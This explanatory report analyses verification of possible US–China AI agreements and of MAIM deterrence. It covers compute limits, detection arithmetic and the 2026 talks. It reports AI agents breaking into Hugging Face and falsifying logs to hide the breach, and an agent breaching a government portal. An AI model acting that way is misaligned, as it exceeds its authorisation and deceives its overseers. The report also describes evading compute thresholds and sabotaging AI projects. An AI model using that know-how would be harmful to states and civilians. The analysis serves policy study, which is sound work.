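# Transparency and verification for an AI arms-control or deterrence agreement, and why a leading state might refuse them

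## Frontier AI development and the US–China talks in 2026

Rival states can restrain each other's development of artificial intelligence in two broad ways. They can agree on limits, as they have done with nuclear weapons, or each can threaten to stop the other before it gains a decisive advantage. Both approaches depend on information, because a government that cannot tell whether its rival is holding back has little reason to hold back itself. The rival often most wants to keep secret the facts that would show whether it is holding back. A state that is ahead has more to keep secret and may refuse to disclose it. The United States and China matter most because their companies build nearly all of the most capable systems and their governments spent much of 2026 talking about the risks.

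### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A model that counted as frontier last year usually no longer does.

To build a frontier AI model, a developer first buys or rents tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, many of them from the American company Nvidia, and runs them in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. After trillions of tokens, the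 weights encode a great deal about language, facts and reasoning.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into this. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of tokens. The factor of six arises because, for each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the program calculates the correction. Training a hypothetical model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 per cent of that peak, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, so 100,000 such chips would finish in about 35 days.

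Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a scoring program or a human judge grades each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the steps behind good attempts more likely. Using the trained model, which engineers call inference, also takes compute, and a developer can often get better answers by letting the model work longer or by running many copies at once. The first training run therefore accounts for only part of the computing behind a model's abilities, which complicates any limit that counts training compute alone.

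The weights are the most valuable secret, because whoever copies them has the model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts the cost of training such systems in the billions of dollars, but a trillion weights take up one or two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Training methods are harder to steal all at once, but a rival that learns them can build its own model with less compute and fewer failed attempts. Companies also guard their data, both the text they have collected and filtered and the tasks they use for reinforcement learning.

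AI developers differ in how much they keep secret. Some publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models, though the developer usually keeps the data and much of the method private. Closed models stay on the developer's computers, and customers use them over the internet. A competitor can still learn something from a closed model through distillation, which involves asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Asia Society lists Chinese distillation of American models among the reasons the two governments find cyber matters so awkward to discuss.

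### The size of the American lead

The United States is the leading state and China the follower. Few people dispute the order, but the distance is much harder to state.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in May 2026 that the best open model performed about as well as the best closed model had four months earlier. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

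Neither number measures the gap between the United States and China, even though several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI compared two ways of releasing a model, and the British institute compared two models on one kind of skill. Such comparisons also mostly cover models that companies have released. American and Chinese companies may be using better models internally while they finish testing them, and outsiders do not know which side is holding back more. Distillation makes the gap harder to judge because it can raise a follower's scores without showing that the follower could have reached that level first. A lag that stays the same in months can also become a wider gap in ability if progress speeds up, because models then improve more in four months than they used to.

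Later statements are judgements rather than measurements. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, quoted Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, as saying after the September summit that the United States keeps an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief may matter as much in bargaining as the actual size of the US lead.

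US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he pointed to how few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia processors that the United States licenses for sale to China, Chinese buyers were ordering while the country built up its own chip industry. This is weak evidence, because low orders could equally reflect a decision to favour domestic suppliers whatever their quality. Bessent was also defending his government's export policy at the time.

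China can be months behind in models and years behind in chips because its developers can train on chips they already own or rent computing power in data centres abroad. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department introduced new restrictions on this remote access. If those restrictions hold, the gap in models could widen, but none of these estimates shows by how much or supports a single figure for the American lead.

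### Why restraint comes up at all

One reason is loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. This worry was fairly abstract until recently. In 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own) built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA cites both as the sort of event that the US–China talks might cover. In both cases agents gained unauthorised access, but neither case involved a system that nobody could stop. The same failure could do much more damage with more capable agents.

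Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems vastly more capable than people in every field, according to VOA.

A criminal group or a government could use a capable model to attack computer networks or help design a pathogen, even if the model works as intended. Asia Society notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, and suggests that technical exchanges may be easiest to begin on this topic because neither the US nor China wants such capabilities to spread to third parties.

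Another fear is that AI could give one state a lasting military and economic advantage over all the others. Both governments treat that advantage as a prize. War on the Rocks (2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and the instruction in China's latest five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence arrangement in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, is a response to this fear in particular.

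Loss of control and misuse threaten both countries, so each has a reason to discuss them with the other. But the pursuit of dominance gives them a reason to resist limits. A limit that would make everyone safer from an uncontrolled system could also erase the leading state's advantage, or let a follower overtake it by cheating.

### The talks, from Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials had met about AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US administration. According to Asia Society, this was because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran it without support from any institution that had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

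The current talks date from the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a government-to-government dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement.

It took until September for both governments to commit publicly to a dialogue on AI. Before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for each side to notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent described this as moving "from opaque to more transparency". The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both but used the term AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the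 two texts, which nearly match apart from the terminology, though the American version has the next exchange taking place "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026".

The texts leave out most of what an incident channel would need to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger a message, or what the message would have to contain. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

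That first step is difficult because private companies build the models and neither government has a settled way of keeping track of them. A government can hardly assure a rival about work it cannot itself inspect. In the United States, the body with the most experience of testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary arrangements with the companies and cannot block a release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, for classified tests of their cyber capabilities. According to Asia Society, China still lacks a clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

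In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The new American restrictions on remote access to chips followed six days later, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed them.

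Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. The most specific result became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA found that no written statement from the talks contains this. In the interview, Bessent first applied the rule to "any military decisions that SI makes", then gave a much narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the narrower version, a commander might approve an operation once and leave every later strike to software. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, raised this problem and noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems. *Xi meets Trump, calling for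 continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but does not confirm it.

Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change of tone for Trump, who had resisted regulating the technology. However, he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

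Nothing in this sequence limits the development of frontier AI. It does not require any company in either country to use less training compute or to delay or abandon a model, and it has no provision for verification. War on the Rocks makes both points about the September measures and classes them as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental conflict. Such steps, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, can be useful, but they are not arms control. The November understanding comes closer to a rule of conduct, but it covers the military use of AI, not its development, and, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted, neither government has said how it would monitor compliance.

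The follow-up so far has been American and domestic. On 3 December officials met six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to discuss carrying out the administration's AI accord, a set of undertakings by American developers. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to aim for a board committee's review of their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). China is not a party to the accord, and the audits give it no access. Trump and Xi were expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could put the military understanding or the guardrails in writing.

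## Transparency, monitoring and verification: three different things

Even if Chinese officials saw the audits that American AI companies have agreed to, they could not use them to check American restraint, because there is no American limit on frontier AI to compare the findings with. An arrangement can reveal a good deal about a laboratory without informing a rival government, or inform that government without showing whether anyone has kept a promise.

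### What each term means

A transparency measure is any step a state takes to let others learn about its AI development. A government might publish a list of its largest data centres or invite foreign scientists to watch a safety test. The government decides what to show, and it need not have promised anything beforehand.

Monitoring means collecting information about another state's activity, with or without that state's help. Unaided monitoring needs no permission and includes satellite photography, intercepting communications and recruiting spies. Arms-control treaties call the technical methods "national technical means". Cooperative monitoring requires the consent of the observed state, which may file declarations, admit inspectors or share records. The two can be combined. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, either side could ask the other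 to open its missile silos for a set period so that the requesting side's satellites could confirm which type of missile was inside, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

Verification means using such information to judge whether a state is keeping a defined commitment. UNIDIR and the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), the report of a panel of government experts, also count gathering the information as part of verification, but both treat judging compliance as the purpose. An intelligence agency can monitor a rival's data centres for years without verifying anything if the rival never agreed to limit them.

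Verification therefore needs a defined commitment, evidence, a standard of judgement and someone to apply it. *Proving the Negative* (Mark Daley, 2026) sketches an agreement that illustrates all four. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation on specified chips, and neither would carry out an undeclared run above that threshold.

This commitment is narrow enough to check, but negotiators would still have to settle what counts as one run. A developer could train a model for two months, stop just below the threshold and resume later under another name. The UN panel lists precise treaty language among the factors that determine whether anyone can detect a breach. Negotiators sometimes change the commitment itself to make it easier to check. The United States and the Soviet Union banned all their land-based intermediate-range missiles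 in 1987 partly because, as UNIDIR notes, zero is easier to verify than a small permitted number. Under a total ban, a single missile proves a violation. An AI agreement that allowed most training runs and forbade a few would lack this advantage.

Evidence would come from the declarations, records of chip use and whatever each side could learn on its own. Officials would then need a standard for interpreting it. If a Chinese data centre drew more power than its declared work explained, the cause might be a hidden run, a careless declaration or an unrelated job. The UN panel distinguishes deliberate breaches from inadvertent ones, for which it recommends advice and help. An international body could collect and assess the evidence, but the panel leaves the final decision about compliance to the states, so Washington and Beijing could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

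A confidence-building measure is distinguished by its purpose, which is to avoid accidental conflict. CNAS's think-tank report *AI and International Stability* (2021) lists transparency, notification and monitoring as the usual methods. Such measures can therefore use the same tools as verification without limiting anyone's weapons. Under the Vienna Document, for instance, states in Europe and North America exchange information about their armed forces. Russia stopped sharing its own in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. War on the Rocks suggests that departures from expected behaviour can at least give early warning, even though such measures are easy to abandon.

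### Hotlines, safety reports, evaluators and auditors

An incident hotline, such as the channel that the United States and China announced in September, is a confidence-building measure. Each message also provides transparency, but neither government can use the channel to verify anything, because neither has promised to report a defined class of incident. If no message arrives, there may have been no incident, a company may have missed one, or the other government may have chosen not to report it.

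The Cold War hotline was useful despite the same limitation. War on the Rocks recounts that American leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, and that Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election. A hotline was enough in each case because one leader wanted the other to know something.

Even with a binding threshold for reporting incidents, each government could verify the other's reports only if it could detect incidents independently. Sometimes it already could. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital's logs might show the intrusion, and Beijing could compare them with Washington's report. But if an agent escaped its operators' control inside an American laboratory and got no further, it would leave no such trace in China.

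Anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, can read a published safety report, in which a developer describes the tests it ran on a new model. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. Once a rival can use the model, it can repeat some of the tests, but these won't reveal whether the developer keeps a stronger model for internal use, which would probably worry the rival more than anything in the report. A report that a model performed safely in testing also applies only to that model and doesn't commit anyone to stop at a given level of capability.

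Outside evaluators embedded in a laboratory could see much more. With access to unreleased models and to the engineers, they could follow a training run as it happened and notice where the laboratory's practice differed from its safety report. But if they report to the company, or publish a summary for the American public, a Chinese official learns only that evaluators working under an agreement with an American company are satisfied.

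The auditors of the White House Accord have the same limitation. Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this one-page voluntary document on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator tests them again. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that the text sets no qualifications for auditors and no test methods, does not require anyone to publish the results and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision. Under these terms, a company could choose and pay its own auditor.

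The accord contains commitments and provides for evidence and for someone to judge it. But the evidence goes to the board, and the standard is that the technology should behave "as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. A model built to give the United States a decisive military advantage could meet that standard if it did what the company wanted.

Before a rival could rely on evaluators or auditors, the two governments would have to write down a commitment that matters to the rival, such as a limit on training compute or advance notice of large training runs. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which has Chinese and Western contributors, examines how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. An inspector could check the claim that a data centre ran no training job above 10²⁶ FLOP between January and March, but not a goal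 as broad as "keep AI under human control".

The rival would also need a reason to believe the inspectors. It might help choose them, or they might give it records that its own experts could test. If an American auditor's findings reached Beijing only through the US government, Beijing would have little more than that government's word. The inspectors' mandate would have to cover more than the sites a company offered for audit, since an honest report on one laboratory does not rule out a secret project in another. The rival would need a way to question anything suspicious and a deadline for the answer. It would probably have to offer equal access in return because, as UNIDIR observes, states can usually expect only as much intrusion into others' affairs as they accept into their own. These additions would turn a domestic audit into cooperative monitoring that could support verification, but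 they would also expose far more of the laboratory to a foreign state.

### When verification is adequate

No government can see everything a rival does, so each has to decide how much verification is enough. According to UNIDIR, verification is adequate if it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond, and complete certainty is neither achievable nor necessary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), an Oxford-led study, observes that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable.

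Some invented numbers show how probability and time interact. Suppose that a state begins a forbidden training run and that the other side's monitoring has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it in any month. The chance of missing it in one month is then 0.8, and over n months:

P(detection) = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

This gives about 49 per cent for a three-month run and about 74 per cent for a six-month run. Reaching 90 per cent within three months would require a monthly chance of about 54 per cent.

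The formula optimistically assumes that each month brings an independent chance of detection. A state that hides a run well enough to escape notice in January may hide it the same way in February, so the chance of detecting it over six months could be little better than the chance over one.

The observing state also needs time to act. If it takes a month to confirm a warning and respond, it must detect a three-month training run within the first two months, and the chance of that is 36 per cent. Daley points out that detecting a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

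Monitoring produces false alarms as well. Suppose that the observing state puts the chance of a violation during a given six-month period at 5 per cent. Its system catches 74 per cent of violations in that time, and it also raises an alarm in 10 per cent of the six-month periods in which the rival complies. In 1,000 such periods, the expected results are roughly these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
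|---|---|---|---|
| Rival violates | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Rival complies | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 132 | 868 | 1,000 |

Only 37 of the 132 alarms, about 28 per cent, are real. Most are false even though the system catches nearly three-quarters of violations, because states comply far more often than they cheat. A government that left the treaty, or attacked a data centre, whenever an alarm sounded would usually be punishing a state that had complied. Six months without an alarm is fairly reassuring, since it lowers the estimated chance of a violation from 5 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

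A second check of a different kind would make alarms much more reliable. If inspectors followed up every alarm, confirming 80 per cent of real violations and wrongly accusing 5 per cent of complying states, about 86 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real violations. Some treaties provide for such follow-up. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections anywhere, with no right of refusal, although the UN panel notes that under some agreements states hardly ever use such powers.

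Incomplete coverage is a separate problem. Harack and colleagues imagine a foolproof system that covers 80 per cent of a state's computing hardware, and ask how much the other side should worry about the rest. A state that cheated would use the unmonitored chips, so 80 per cent coverage does not mean an 80 per cent chance of catching a violation. The risk depends on how much computing the unmonitored chips could do. If the state owned a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the unmonitored 200,000 could finish a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 days. If it owned only 50,000, the unmonitored 10,000 would need almost a year.

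Monitoring that is too weak to give reliable warning may still discourage cheating, because a cheating state cannot be sure of escaping notice. UNIDIR adds that this works only if the state cares about the consequences of being caught. A government that expected a lasting advantage from one successful run might well accept a 49 per cent risk of detection.

### Three inspections or seven

A government cannot use this arithmetic to decide which risk to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

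Each number reflected a government's political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and according to Daley, no technical expert had produced either one. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise on the number would not necessarily have produced a deal. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

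Suppose that 50 unexplained tremors occurred in a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who picked sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 14 per cent chance with seven. If better instruments cut the list of suspicious tremors to ten, those chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent. Better instruments would therefore have improved detection more than four extra inspections. Whether 30 per cent was enough would still have depended on how much harm a single secret test could do and how far Moscow suspected the inspectors of being spies.

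The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton in *The Politics of Verification* (1999). She found that the dominant American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered a stable agreement. In her account, interests conflict within states as well as between them, so an agreement needs a coalition that supports a particular amount and type of verification. She concluded that the end of the Cold War had not settled how much verification was appropriate.

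Opponents of an agreement can exploit this by demanding more certainty than any system could provide. In the test-ban debate they pointed to cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The technique was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Daley explains that opponents could stress the assumptions most favourable to evasion. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article in the journal Science & Global Security, goes further, arguing that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then wrongly presented them as a fatal flaw in seismic verification.

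The Reagan administration maintained that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be unverifiable, but according to one analysis, many of its officials opposed any ban. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites this as a likely case of verification being used as a pretext. But the study also finds genuine concerns about verifiability behind the great majority of arms-control proposals, so a government cannot dismiss every objection as a pretext.

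Although the choice of a verification standard is partly political, technical evidence can rule out some positions. Instruments have detection limits, researchers can measure false-alarm rates, and a state must use resources to hide an explosion or a training run. Nobody could honestly claim, for example, that a system with a 20 per cent monthly chance of detection gives near-certain warning of a three-month run. But the same system would not be worthless if the violation took a year to become dangerous, because the chance of catching it within 12 months would be about 93 per cent, assuming the monthly chances were independent.

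Rivals can narrow the dispute further by testing methods together before they negotiate. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley proposes similar joint work on AI, in much shorter cycles because the technology changes quickly. For a limit on training compute, such tests could show what size of hidden training run a given system would detect, how often and how soon. How quickly a state needs to detect a run would still depend partly on the size of its lead. A state two years ahead could tolerate discovering a rival's three-month run after it had finished, but a state four months ahead might by then have lost most of its advantage.

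## Treaty limits and deterrence: what each requires a rival to see

How much a government needs to see, and how soon, depends on what it means to do with the information. The United States and China could agree to cap AI development, or only to warn each other before large training runs. Without any agreement, each could threaten to sabotage the other if it seemed close to a decisive advantage. These arrangements put different demands on the observer:

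| | Cap on development | Advance warning only | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who observes | Both states, perhaps with a joint body, inside the host's facilities | A joint body that checks companies' records, with each state's intelligence services as a backstop | Each state's intelligence services, mostly without consent |
| What counts as a breach | Any training above the limit | A large run that nobody declared | A project that a rival believes could bring dominance |
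| When detection must come | Before the developer finishes and copies the model | Early enough to leave the rival time to prepare | Early enough to confirm the threat and disable the project |
| What follows | Demands to stop, penalties, withdrawal from the treaty | Closer inspection, loss of market access | Covert sabotage, then open attack |

### A cap on development

A cap forbids training runs above an agreed amount of compute, so each government needs evidence that the other has no such run under way, including at undeclared sites. A run above the limit breaks the agreement even if the developer announces it. The other side also has to detect a violation before the developer copies the finished weights, because a government can close a data centre but can hardly prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

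Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a deadly AI accident might lead Trump and Xi to agree to a complete halt. But he said the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped does not yet exist. A complete halt is the hardest limit to verify because observers would have to detect even small hidden runs. If the limit were a cap set well above ordinary commercial training, they could look only for very large ones.

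*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an intermediate proposal, "Plan A", by Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress. Under this plan, the US and China would agree to develop AI more slowly and with radical transparency for roughly a decade. Because development would continue, each side would have to monitor the other's permitted work as well as search for forbidden work.

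Better training methods would also, over a decade, weaken any cap set in FLOP. If they halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after three years a developer that kept to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could build what had once taken 8 × 10²⁶. As Daley points out, a training run within the limit could then produce the outcome the limit was meant to prevent. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap. To know by how much, they would need information about training methods, which companies guard closely.

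### Advance warning without a cap

Daley sketches an agreement under which both states declare large training runs in advance. It sets no limit on the size of a run, so a state breaches it only by concealing a large run.

National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two states would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if the two did not match. The governments would agree in advance on what counted as a significant breach. Daley suggests graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or suspending reciprocal market access.

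Advance notice of a training run gives the rival time to respond. Suppose the agreement requires 60 days' notice and a developer plans a 35-day run. The rival then learns of the model 95 days before it is finished, which gives it a chance to strengthen its networks against new cyber capabilities or bring forward a run of its own. If the developer hides the run and the rival discovers it on day 20, only 15 days remain, though that may still be enough for some emergency measures.

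Finding undeclared runs would take much the same equipment as policing a cap, but developers would have less reason to hide because they could carry on legally. A government that still wanted to cheat might build a secret cluster. It could also have four companies train the same model in turn for 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, so that no single job reached a threshold of 10²⁶. Each company's records would look compliant on their own, so the secretariat would have to notice that the weights had passed from one company to the next. Some of the chips might be in other countries, and Daley accepts that those countries' governments would have to cooperate too.

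Daley considers such a bargain plausible only if neither government expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is based on the expectation that a small lead will become one.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, because the rival could either use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and bring disaster on everyone.

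In their view, no major power would wait to find out which. AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and sabotage, so a state that bids for dominance should expect others to disable its project before it is finished, and this should discourage it from trying. On their account, this situation arises by default, without long treaty negotiations, once states recognise the position they are in.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. MAIM instead threatens sabotage before the rival has attacked anyone. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat MAIM as a form of arms control. They write that a state can deter an opponent by convincing it that its action will fail or that the consequences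 will be unacceptable. MAIM relies mainly on the prospect of failure, so the state making the threat has to know that a project exists, where it is and how far it has progressed.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of steps that a state might take against a rival's AI project. The state starts by spying on it. It then turns to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, the state can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. It could then physically attack data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary. The worst case is wider hostilities.

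Covert attacks require more information than open ones. To corrupt a training run unnoticed, a saboteur has to know the software, the network and perhaps the staff, while a missile strike requires only the site's coordinates. A state that protects its secrets well may therefore leave its rival with only the more violent options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone and would be dangerously unstable.

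Discussion of physical attack has moved beyond theory. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) reported in September that a former US national security official had called for preparations to begin on drills in response to China's AI development. The headline refers to strikes on Chinese data centres. The advice came from outside the government and does not show that either state has adopted such a policy.

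An attack might also gain less time than its planners hoped, because developers save copies of the weights during training and can resume from them after a failure. Suppose the hypothetical run, which keeps 100,000 chips busy for 35 days, is attacked on day 21, when it is 60 per cent complete, and all the chips are destroyed. If the developer has a recent copy and another 20,000 chips elsewhere, it can finish in about 69 days instead of the remaining 14. The attack has delayed the model by about 55 days, and the attacker now has to find the second site.

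### The upkeep MAIM calls for

Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence will need work to stay stable. They want rivals to make the escalation steps clear to each other, and to develop cyberattacks that can disable an AI project, so that physical force is less tempting. They also want data centres built in remote places, where an attack would put fewer civilians at risk.

States must also be able to tell a destabilising project from acceptable use, or they might attack a data centre that only runs consumer services. On this account, a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections instead of relying on spies alone.

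For the longer term they suggest AI-assisted inspection, which they call speculative. An AI system on the site would examine code and commands, then report only whether the facility was creating new destabilising models. In principle it would reveal nothing else, whereas human inspectors might remember or leak what they had seen. Both states would first have to trust the program and agree on which models count as destabilising.

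That second condition is a problem for MAIM today, with or without AI inspectors. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, assesses the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence: a state must communicate a clear red line, crossing it must trigger a response, and the threat of punishment must be credible. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford compares MAIM with MAD, whose red line is a nuclear attack.

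Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human capabilities in all strategically important domains, while Hendrycks and colleagues refer to nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence analyst would need a sign that appears months before such a system exists, which neither definition provides. A very large training run is relatively easy to notice, but it may produce an ordinary commercial model. AI systems that do most of the work of improving AI would be more worrying, but from outside they could look like any other heavy use of chips.

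Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Experts can check such a measurement against an objective standard, and Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent for AI. Methods for examining what goes on inside a model have not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

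### Chips that look like a bid for dominance

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raises four objections to MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He thinks states would watch the wrong indicators, progress could outpace their monitoring, development would be too dispersed to track, and the spying itself could cause a conflict.

In his example of a false positive, or false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. They sabotage the project, and China may retaliate. A false negative is the opposite error, as when American agencies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first.

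Chips can be a poor indicator, as the stockpile shows. With 300,000 chips, China could run a busy cloud service or finish the 35-day training run described above in about 12 days. Arnold wants analysts to also track advances in algorithms, model designs and the efficient use of data. He cites R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, and senior US officials said it surprised them. R1 is good evidence that governments can misjudge what a company will achieve with its chips, but weaker evidence that they would miss a bid for dominance, because DeepSeek released the model to the public and a state making such a bid would presumably hide its own.

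Arnold worries that a breakthrough could come within days, before a rival had a clear picture. That concern applies less to the stockpile, because China would have to install, power and connect the chips before training anything on them, and American analysts could use that time to learn more. The danger is greater once the chips are running, since an operator could then move them from customers' work to AI research without building anything.

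Chips spread over fifty Chinese cities would suit a cloud service better than a single huge training run, which should reassure the Americans, but would also give them fifty sites to watch. Arnold suspects that Chinese intelligence has the easier task, because he counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models and considers their security lax. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted inspection could help when development needs less centralisation. Arnold replies that the tools do not exist, and may not exist until after progress has passed the critical point.

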